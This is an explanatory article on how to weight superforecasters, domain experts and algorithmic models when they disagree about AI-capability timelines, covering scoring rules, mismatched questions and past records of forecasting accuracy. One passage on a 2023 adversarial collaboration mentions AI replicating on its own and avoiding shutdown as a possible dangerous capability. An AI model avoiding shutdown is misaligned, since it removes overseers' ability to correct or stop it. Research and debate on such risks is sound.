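# How to weight superforecasters, domain experts and algorithmic models when they disagree about AI capabilities

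## The three kinds of forecaster and how their forecasts are scored

On a large survey panel in spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it by 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and when, come from three kinds of source. Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers picked for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Domain experts know the subject professionally, whatever their record as forecasters. Algorithmic models are procedures that turn data into a forecast without anyone judging the case at hand. When these sources disagree, anyone who needs a single number has to decide how much weight to give each. People usually base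 that decision on past scores, so it matters how each group is defined and what the scores measure.

### Superforecasters and Metaculus Pros

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, ran four forecasting tournaments in which five university teams competed to put accurate probabilities on world events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes questions on topics including oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project won and called its best performers "superforecasters".

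*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) explains how the selection worked. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers. The project randomly assigned them to 12 conditions, which differed in training and in whether people worked alone, in teams or in a prediction market. After a year, it put the top five performers from each condition, 60 people in all and roughly the top 2%, into five elite teams of 12. It continued to pick the top 2% at the end of each year (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

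If the chosen 60 had only been lucky in their first year, they would have slipped back toward the average in the second, and they did not. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe forecasting skill as a stable trait, and Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, puts the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next at 0.65. That suggests a lasting skill, with a good deal of noise in each year's results. Unlike the other volunteers, the superforecasters had each other as teammates, so their later accuracy reflects both talent and the effect of a strong team.

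The company Good Judgment certifies superforecasters and owns the trademark on the word. It recruits them from Good Judgment Open, a public site with more than 100,000 users, based on "accuracy, quality, and other factors", according to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* Hatch writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that candidates must have forecast on at least 100 questions there before the company will consider them.

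Hatch also insists that the "Pro" forecasters of Metaculus, another forecasting platform, are not superforecasters. The label is indeed different, but Pros are selected in much the same way. Metaculus replied in July 2026 that it chooses Pros based on several years of forecasts, that each has at least 176 resolved questions and the median Pro over 900, and that by its own estimate all of them have ranked in the top 0.1% on the platform. A result for one group is therefore decent, though not conclusive, evidence about the other.

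The tournament that first identified superforecasters tested a fairly narrow skill. In its first two years, the questions were about geopolitics and stayed open for 102 days on average. Forecasting what AI will do in 2030 requires a longer view and different knowledge, so we need evidence to tell whether the skill carries over.

### Domain experts

"Expert" is the least precise of the labels. The forecasts at the start of this section come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) breaks down the 277 who answered that round: 97 did research at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Economists and think-tank staff made up 57% of these experts, so the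 "median expert" of such a panel is quite different from the median AI researcher.

Domain experts differ in what they know. A computer scientist may understand why a benchmark is hard, while an economist may understand how slowly firms adopt new tools. Staff at an AI company may have seen models that nobody outside has used, but they may also have a stake in the answer. A survey that reports a single expert figure combines these groups' forecasts, with weights that depend on who agreed to take part.

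Some people also belong to two groups, because experts are defined by their profession and proven forecasters by their record. For example, Metaculus lists Peter Wildeford as one of its Pros, and he also co-founded an AI policy think tank and forecasts AI among other subjects.

### Algorithmic models

Several of the algorithmic models in use work with one quantity, the task time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines it as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. To estimate it, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* takes over a hundred software tasks, fits a curve to the AI's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Four kinds of model are in common use:

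- A no-change rule forecasts that a quantity will stay where it is. When LEAP put its questions in April 2026 the 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours, so the rule's forecast for the end of the year was 1.5 hours.
- A trend line fits past data and continues the fit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which implies a fourfold increase every fourteen months.
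- A compute model derives dates from computing power, spending and algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Model, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises, estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it takes to build an AI that a leading company would keep for coding even at the price of firing its human engineers.
- An AI forecasting system is a language model, usually with search and several runs combined, that outputs probabilities. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, tested 17 language models this way, some of them with retrieved news articles.

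All of these depend on human judgment, because people choose the data, the curve and the parameters, and those choices can change the forecast substantially. METR preferred an exponential curve because it fitted the data through March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. In April 2025, one forecaster's version of a time-horizon model in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave 2027 as the median date for a superhuman coder, and in May the updated model gave 2029. *Timelines Forecast* also includes an "all-things-considered" forecast, in which the modellers adjust for geopolitics, the economy and whatever else they think the models miss. This forecast is a judgment by domain experts and should be grouped with their other forecasts when comparing sources.

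### Probabilities and quantiles

A forecaster can answer a yes-or-no question with a probability, such as a 25% chance that an event happens by the end of 2027. They answer questions about dates or amounts with quantiles. For a date, the median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the 25% quantile is the year by which they give it a 25% chance. AI 2027 reports a median with an 80% interval, which conventionally leaves a 10% chance on either side. In April 2025 its median was 2027 and its interval ran from 2025 to 2039, so most of the interval lay after the median.

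Quantiles often carry a condition that drops out of the headline. LEAP's experts gave a median 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Supposing that this happens, they put the 25% quantile at 2039, the median at 2050 and the 75% quantile at 2065. The condition itself has only an 80% chance, so their overall probability for 2050 is nearer 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and even odds arrive some years later. (The sum is approximate, since it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.)

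A median date alone is also nearly useless for scoring. It amounts to a 50% forecast that the event will happen by that year, which earns the same score whether or not it does. To compare a source whose median is 2028 with one whose median is 2030, one has to find the probability each gives for a common date. That takes at least one more quantile or an assumption about the shape of the probability curve.

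### The Brier score and the log score

Let *f* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The two standard scores are:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Log score = ln(*f*) if the event happened, ln(1 − *f*) if it did not

A perfect forecast scores 0 on both. Brier scores get worse as they rise toward 1, and log scores get worse as they fall below 0. Take two forecasters who give 5% and 25% to the same event:

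| Forecast | Brier, event happened | Log, event happened | Brier, event did not happen | Log, event did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | −3.00 | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | −1.39 | 0.0625 | −0.29 |

If the event happens, the forecaster who gave 5% receives a penalty 1.6 times as large as the other forecaster's under the Brier score and more than twice as large under the log score. The 5% forecaster scores slightly better each time such an event doesn't happen, but making up for the one miss takes about six of those questions under the Brier score and about seven under the log score.

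The Brier and log scores differ more when a forecaster gives a very low probability to an event that happens. A forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.998, not much worse than the 0.9025 for 5%, because the Brier score cannot exceed 1. The log score falls to −6.91, and for a forecast of exactly zero it is negative infinity. Mellers and colleagues, in their 2014 paper, call the logarithmic rule the most punitive of the three they tried, and their findings held under all three. But when sources disagree about small probabilities, the choice of rule can change how far apart their records look.

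Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is *q* and states *f* expects a score of *q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*², which is smallest when *f* equals *q*.

Published Brier scores come on two scales, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable. The Good Judgment Project added the squared errors for "it happens" and "it does not", so its scores run from 0 to 2. On that scale, a 90% forecast of an event that fails to happen scores 1.62, twice the 0.81 given by the formula above. Even specialists make mistakes with these scores. The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues gives the two-part formula but prints a score of 0.16 for a 60% forecast that came true, when the formula gives 0.32.

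### Calibration, difficulty and baselines

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is desirable but not enough to make a forecaster useful. Someone who knows that 10% of the events in a question set will happen can say 10% every time and be perfectly calibrated without indicating which events are more likely. A useful forecaster also separates the likely events from the unlikely ones, a quality researchers call resolution.

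Checking calibration takes many outcomes because each question resolves only to yes or no. Distinguishing a true rate of 70% from one of 60% at two standard errors takes roughly 90 resolved questions, all forecast at the same probability. The first two tournament years closed 199 questions in total, and a set of AI milestones seldom has close to that many. Some AI outcomes are also uncertain. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

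A raw score means little until one knows how hard the questions were. Suppose a source averages 0.08 on questions where only 5% of the events happened. That looks excellent, yet a rule that says 5% every time would score 0.0475. Another source averages 0.20 on questions that split evenly, where the same kind of rule scores 0.25. The second source has shown skill and the first has shown none. A common way to express this is

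skill = 1 − (source's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

which comes to 0.2 for the source on the evenly split questions and to −0.68 for the other. The baseline can be a flat 50%, the base rate, a no-change rule or the forecast of a crowd. For AI capabilities, which have mostly been rising, a no-change rule is an easy opponent and a trend line is a much fairer one.

Lead time matters as much as subject. In the last week of questions in the tournament's second year, superforecasters averaged 0.07 and untrained people working alone averaged 0.26 (on the 0-to-2 scale). Superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week, so comparing that score with the untrained group's last-week score would make the two groups look equal.

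The cleanest way to compare sources is to score them on the same questions at the same time. Mellers and colleagues let people choose their questions, so they standardised the scores within each question. Metaculus uses a head-to-head score on the questions that both its Pros and its bots answered. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that a score below zero means the bots did worse. Hatch objects to claims that AI has caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench because the newer models and the superforecasters have answered entirely different questions there.

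### One forecaster, a group's median, and a weight

Most published comparisons are of groups. Suppose three people give 20%, 60% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.27. Their median forecast of 60% scores 0.16, and their mean forecast of 57% scores 0.19. The mean forecast's Brier score always equals the average individual score minus the variance of the forecasts, so it is never worse than that average. The median has no such guarantee, but a few extreme answers affect it less, which is one reason surveys tend to use it.

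Karger and colleagues use the median superforecaster forecast as their human yardstick, so their comparison measures the group's accuracy. A single superforecaster is less accurate than that median, and comparing the median with one professor's forecast makes individual superforecasters look better than they are. Pooling also helps less when people share their mistakes, because independent errors tend to cancel but an error that everyone picked up from the same chart remains in the median undiminished.

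A weight is the share that one source's forecast has in a combined forecast. With three sources the simplest version is

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃

where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. If superforecasters say 25%, experts 5% and a trend line 60%, equal weights give 30%, and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 26%. Performance weights tie the shares to past scores. The Good Judgment Project's own pooling formula did this for individuals, counting people more if they had been more accurate or had put in more effort.

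Deferring to one source means giving it a weight of 1 and the others 0. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* points out that picking a small elite works the same way, giving you better forecasters but fewer of them. Deference discards the information in the other sources, so it makes sense when the chosen source has already taken their forecasts into account. That is a real possibility with superforecasters, because the project's training told people to average the estimates they could find from models, polls and expert panels. A superforecaster who followed that advice has already given the experts and the trend line some weight, so averaging all three counts part of the same evidence twice.

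## Finding out what the disagreement is about

Before weighting two sources, check that they are forecasting the same thing. Often they are not, and an average of their numbers is then a forecast of nothing in particular. Five things have to match:

- the event, including whether the AI only has to exist or also has to be in use
- the resolution rule, meaning who or what decides that the event has happened
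- the date of the forecast
- the conditions attached to it
- the statistic, which may be a probability, a median date, an average or a share of people

When two forecasts are for different questions, one can sometimes be converted to match the other. If it can't, the two numbers do not belong in the same pool.

### The same event

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The pooled answers of 1,714 researchers gave even odds by 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On a separate question, the pooled answers of 774 researchers gave even odds only by 2116 for "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more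 cheaply than people.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the two answers are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but respondents may have thought about adoption anyway when the question mentioned occupations. They may also have pictured physical work for one question and not the other. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to say when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about these hard cases first could have led them to give later dates for full automation.

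Later reports can also misdescribe the event that was forecast. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording had excluded deployment. The same report offers a way to avoid this mistake by separating the first existence of a capability, its use in widely adopted products, and its measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

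The 2047 figure is the closer match for a question about what AI will be able to do. But the 2116 figure still matters, because answers that depend this much on wording should not be treated as accurate even to the nearest decade.

### The same resolution rule

Each Metaculus question about AGI defines it by its own criteria. In late October 2025, forecasters on Anthony's 2020 question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, expected such a system in October 2027. On Barnett's question from the same year, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, they expected general AI in June 2033. These dates are almost six years apart, and a headline could call either of them the Metaculus forecast for AGI.

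*Forecasting AGI*, a 2025 comparison of prediction markets, lists some of the criteria for the later date. The system must average at least 90% on MMLU (academic knowledge) and 90% on APPS (programming), and meet a robotics requirement. Sarma and colleagues think these criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI, so they expect such platforms to give earlier dates. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues that the bar is too high because it includes robotics, where progress is slower, and too low because it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

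The direction of the error is therefore hard to guess. A question on the prediction market Manifold required an AI able to perform any intellectual task a human can, which sounds more demanding than Metaculus's set of benchmarks. Yet in February 2025 Manifold gave a 47% chance of AGI before 2028, while the Metaculus median was the middle of 2030. *Forecasting AGI* suggests that the different criteria could explain this, with robotics as the likely bottleneck on Metaculus. The sites also have different users, which could explain it too, and the forecasts alone don't show which explanation is right.

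LEAP's AGI question resolves by the majority opinion of a panel, which could agree too late or too soon that AGI has arrived. The definition is strict. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary instead describes a system that outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so quoting it changes the comparison from the 90th-percentile professional to the top human performers.

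### The same date

In 2022, 33 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. The superforecasters made their forecast before ChatGPT came out. Samotsvety, a group of unusually successful forecasters, moved its AGI dates considerably earlier between 2022 and 2023, as 80,000 Hours points out. Part of the 19-year gap therefore reflects when the forecasts were made rather than a difference between cautious generalists and enthusiasts, although the available figures don't show how large a part.

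A difference of a few days in when forecasters answer can matter too. LEAP's panel answered its spring 2026 survey between 20 April and 11 May, and the survey gave 1.5 hours as the current 80% time horizon. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which implies that the horizon will more than double in eight months if the forecaster answered in April, but that progress will almost stop if they answered on 10 May and had seen the update. The published median combines answers from before and after the update, and the no-change forecast one might compare it with rose from 1.5 to 3.1 hours during the survey.

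When two forecasts were made on different dates, the best remedy is to get a newer forecast from whichever source made the older one. If that isn't possible, the change in a third source's forecast between the two dates gives a rough idea of how much to shift the old forecast, provided that the news would have affected both sources' forecasts in a similar way.

### The same conditions

Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but attached no such condition to the question on full automation. An unconditional forecast has to account for the chance of a disruption, such as a major war. If that chance is 10% by 2047, the overall probability of high-level machine intelligence by then is at least 45% (0.9 × 50%), and at most 50% unless a disruption would make such machines more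 likely. This changes the forecast by at most five points, so the condition can explain only a small part of the 69-year gap unless respondents thought a disruption was very likely.

LEAP's condition matters more, because its AGI dates suppose an event to which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. The multiplication that gave 40% for 2050 also converts the other dates:

P(by year) = P(before 2100) × P(by year, if before 2100)

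| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

A straight line between these points puts the overall probability at 25% by about 2042 and 50% by about 2058. The median superforecaster also gave 80% but had a median year of 2047, so the same calculation gives 40% by that year.

These products are only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Imagine three experts who put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 95%. Asked how likely it is by 2050 if it comes at all, they answer 50%, 20% and 90%, in that order. The product of the medians, 80% and 50%, is 40%. But the experts' overall forecasts are 30%, 16% and 86%, with a median of 30%. If the first and third experts swap their second answers, both medians stay the same,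 but the median overall forecast becomes 48%. Anyone who has the individual answers should multiply each expert's two answers first and then take the median.

Conversion can also make a disagreement larger. Metaculus's median of 2033 and LEAP's of 2050 are 17 years apart, but making the LEAP date unconditional widens the gap to about 25 years. Some of that gap surely comes from the stricter definition and the need for a panel majority, which conversion can't correct for.

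### The same statistic

In their first report on LEAP, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. The panel had in fact answered a different question: what percentage of LEAP panellists will choose that scenario in 2030? titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who took up the problem after Yarrow Bouchard spotted it, distinguishes three questions that are easy to confuse:

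- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress was rapid and 20% probability if it wasn't. Their answer to the second question should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. The third question asks for a number of people, and the best answer depends on how the forecast is scored. In titotal's example, it is about 35% under squared error, which the institute uses, and 20% under absolute error. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow should still answer 25% if they expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid regardless.

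The institute corrected the wording, so the report now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists. It defended asking about a panel vote because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, while a vote can be counted and used to score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking about the panel separates a stubborn expert's own view from what the expert thinks peers will conclude. titotal replied that a single question cannot do this, because a forecaster who trusts the panel and one who thinks it votes at random can give the same answer. The suggested fix was to ask for the probability directly and add a question that can be scored.

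Someone weighting sources can't pool the 23% with probabilities, because converting it back to a probability would require knowing what each expert expected of the panel. The answers may not even be shares, since the question was three and a half pages long and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

Less obvious differences in how individual answers are combined can also move a forecast by years. The 2047 date comes from averaging the researchers' probability curves, while LEAP reports medians, and a few very confident people shift a median much less than an average.

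The format of the question also affects the forecasts. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years, and gave the other half fixed dates and asked for probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The 2047 figure weights both groups equally, since nobody knows which format is more accurate. A survey that asks for the number of years will probably produce earlier forecasts than one that asks for probabilities, even if the same people answer both.

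### What remains once the questions match

Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Finding out why is useful because a disagreement caused by missing facts calls for a different response from one caused by a biased sample.

The sources may disagree because one has information the other lacks, such as company staff's early view of new models. 80,000 Hours considers company leaders among those who have been most right about recent progress, though too optimistic. One way to test this explanation is to give both sources the same facts and ask for new forecasts. If the gap closes, the new forecasts should replace the old ones. If a source cannot share what it knows, its forecast may be the only way to use that knowledge, which is a reason to keep the forecast in the pool.

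Sources may also disagree because they reason from different starting points. One forecaster starts with base rates, asking how often changes this large have happened this fast, and usually arrives at a low estimate. Another starts with mechanisms, asking what follows if more computing power keeps producing better models. Sarma and colleagues think the main dispute of this kind is whether scaling up existing methods is enough to reach AGI or new methods are needed. Other disputes concern how fast AI spreads through the economy and how quickly its abilities grow once it helps with AI research. New evidence resolves these disagreements slowly because each side can fit it into its own account.

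Incentives and selection can bias a whole group's forecasts in one direction. Company leaders have products to promote and money to raise. The Samotsvety forecasters were unusually interested in AI, and Metaculus's AGI forecasters seem to be too. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, although checks for response bias found nothing that would change the results much. Adding more people from the same pool does not correct this kind of bias. It is better to work out which way selection biases the group and look for a source that it biases the other way.

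The rest is noise, meaning answers that would change if the same people were asked on another day or in another format. The gap between 17 and 34 years gives a rough estimate of its size for long-range questions. If two groups differ by less than a change of format would produce, they may not really disagree. LEAP's forecasts also leave plenty of room for noise. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from the experts' own uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement between experts. Statistical models can estimate bias, information and noise separately, but they need many forecasts from each source.

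### Looking for cruxes

Two sources that disagree about a distant event may also disagree about an earlier event that leads up to it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an adversarial collaboration in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such earlier disagreements in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested them.

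Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed cruxes. A crux in this project was a question, usually one that resolves by 2030, whose answer would change people's forecasts for 2100. A forecast should already be the average of what the forecaster would believe after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, so nobody can expect in advance to move up or down. But forecasters can estimate how far they will move. In the institute's example, someone at 25% sees a 20% chance that the answer is yes, and would go to 6.2% on a yes and 29.7% on a no. The weighted average is still 25%, but the average size of the move is about 7.5 percentage points.

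A question can be informative to both sides and still fail to bring them together. If both give the same probability of a yes, the expected gap between them after the answer is never smaller than the gap now. They have to disagree about the crux itself. Suppose source A gives 60% to some AI capability by 2030, source B gives 20%, and both regard a certain benchmark result in 2027 as relevant:

| | Chance of the result | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it does not | Forecast now |
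|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Source B | 30% | 48% | 8% | 20% |
| Gap | 50 points | 22 points | 12 points | 40 points |

Either outcome cuts the gap by roughly half or more. It therefore helps to watch near-term events on which the sources already give different probabilities, and to find out how each source's long-range forecast would change with the outcome.

The collaboration found no crux this strong. One of its best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%. Many familiar topics, including near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, were not strong cruxes.

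The eight weeks of discussion did not close the gap either. The concerned group's median went from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to an outside event, the attention that AI risk received after the release of GPT-4. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

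The remaining disagreement was mostly about the long run. Both groups thought AI would very probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. But the skeptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

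The participants were a small group selected because they disagreed, and the topic was catastrophe. Disputes about capabilities should be easier to narrow, because the outcomes arrive sooner and benchmarks give partial answers along the way. The result is still a reason not to treat a forecast of capability as a forecast of risk, since the two sides nearly agreed about capability but differed more than a hundredfold about risk.

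### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

Sometimes a reader can neither align the forecasts any further nor judge the arguments. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can look at when two experts disagree: how well each argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree, what qualified assessors think of them, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right.

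In the adversarial collaboration, well-informed people understood each other's arguments but still did not find them convincing, so an outsider is unlikely to work out who is right from the quality of the debate.

Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Goldman's concern was that followers add little to their leader's opinion. 80,000 Hours reports that every group it reviewed has shortened its timelines in recent years, and Sarma and colleagues treat the agreement between methods as a stronger signal for that reason. But researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus users all saw the same new models come out. Their agreement shows that these models impressed many kinds of people, which is some evidence, but weaker than several separate discoveries would be.

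A domain expert's paper at a leading AI conference shows that reviewers approved of the research. A superforecaster's certification from Good Judgment shows accuracy on questions that were mostly about subjects other than AI. Neither credential measures skill at forecasting AI in particular.

Interests are easier to check, because employment, funding and how a group recruited its members are often public. They indicate the likely direction of an error but seldom its size, so they are a reason to be cautious about the dates company leaders predict, but usually not enough to work out how many years to add.

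The past record is the last of the five, and the only one that produces numbers from which to calculate a weight. Laypeople can also use it, because they can see whether a prediction came true without following the reasoning behind it. Sarma and colleagues point out that there is no record yet for AGI itself, so one has to rely on shorter-range AI questions and on forecasts about other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust either side's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turned out to be mostly right.

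## What records outside AI say about generalists, experts and formulas

The longest forecasting records come from politics, intelligence work, medicine and epidemics. They can supply starting weights, which results on AI can then revise.

### Expert Political Judgment

The best-known evidence against domain experts comes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected forecasts over almost 20 years from 284 experts, including government officials, professors and journalists. In the basic method, as Collins describes it in *Expert Political judgment*, experts saw three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and divided ten points among them by likelihood. They made 28,000 predictions according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining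 and Assessing Good Judgment*, or about 29,000 according to *Forecasting Tournaments*.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The experts who appeared most in the news tended to do worse than less prominent colleagues.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock was too hard on the experts. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the questions were difficult and that the answer options excluded absurd outcomes, such as growth of a million percent, which helped the random guesser. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. But Collins thinks the fair comparison is with the simple rules, and the experts did poorly against those too.

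The book's main experiment found that specialising in a region added little to a general training in the subject. It does not show that amateurs forecast as well as experts, though people often cite the book as proof of that. Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the research on this question for the consultancy Arb in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. When Leech checked the book, the "dilettantes" in the experiment turned out to be experts with PhDs forecasting outside their own area. Superforecasters weren't part of the comparison, because nobody had identified any yet.

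Experts have done much better in other settings. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports, of which 2,013 used words such as "likely" that could be converted to numbers. These forecasts were very well calibrated and separated likely from unlikely events well. Their main fault was underconfidence, whereas Tetlock's experts were overconfident. The analysts were forecasting as part of their regular work, while Tetlock's experts were answering a researcher's questions, so the two records may differ because of the questions as much as the people.

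### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

In November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top forecasters in the IARPA tournament "performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts", even though the analysts could read intercepted communications. His source was a participant in the project.

People usually cite a later study for this figure. Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues compared forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of the company Good Judgment, point out that fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when Ignatius's article appeared and say they do not know what data he had seen.

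Goldstein's team compared the Good Judgment Project's most accurate pooling formula with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal site where analysts traded on the outcomes of events. The formula combined recent forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and stronger psychological test results, and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. Its average Brier score was 0.15, which was 34.7% better than the market's 0.23.

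Leech and Yagudin object that this figure mixes the effect of who was forecasting with the effect of how their forecasts were combined. In the same study, the Good Judgment Project's prediction market for its volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market, but the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Much of the 34.7% therefore seems to come from the formula used to combine the volunteers' forecasts, although nobody has tested this by applying the same formula to the analysts' forecasts.

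A market's accuracy also depends on its design. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. A market with an automated trader that always offers a price was more accurate than one where people could trade only with each other. A classified market has few possible participants, so thin trading is especially likely.

Several smaller problems make the comparison harder to interpret:

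- Goldstein's team chose the formula after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.
- The scoring method gave volunteers a reason to exaggerate the chance of events that could close a question early. The two markets did not have this problem.
- Analysts specialise, but they could trade on any question. An expert on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble.
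- The analysts in the market were volunteers too. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, notes that they were a small part of the analytic workforce and may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues.

The last of these would make analysts in general look too good, and the others probably make them look too bad.

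Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the study had shown superforecasters to be about 30% better than analysts, but Good Judgment confirmed in March 2022 that the study had no separate group of superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer an indirect comparison. In the year after the study, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the pooling formula. If that had also been true a year earlier, a market of superforecasters would have clearly beaten the market of analysts. This is the best argument that superforecasters outperform analysts because it compares one market with another. But it combines results from two years, and there may still have been a difference between the superforecasters' market and the formula that was too small to detect.

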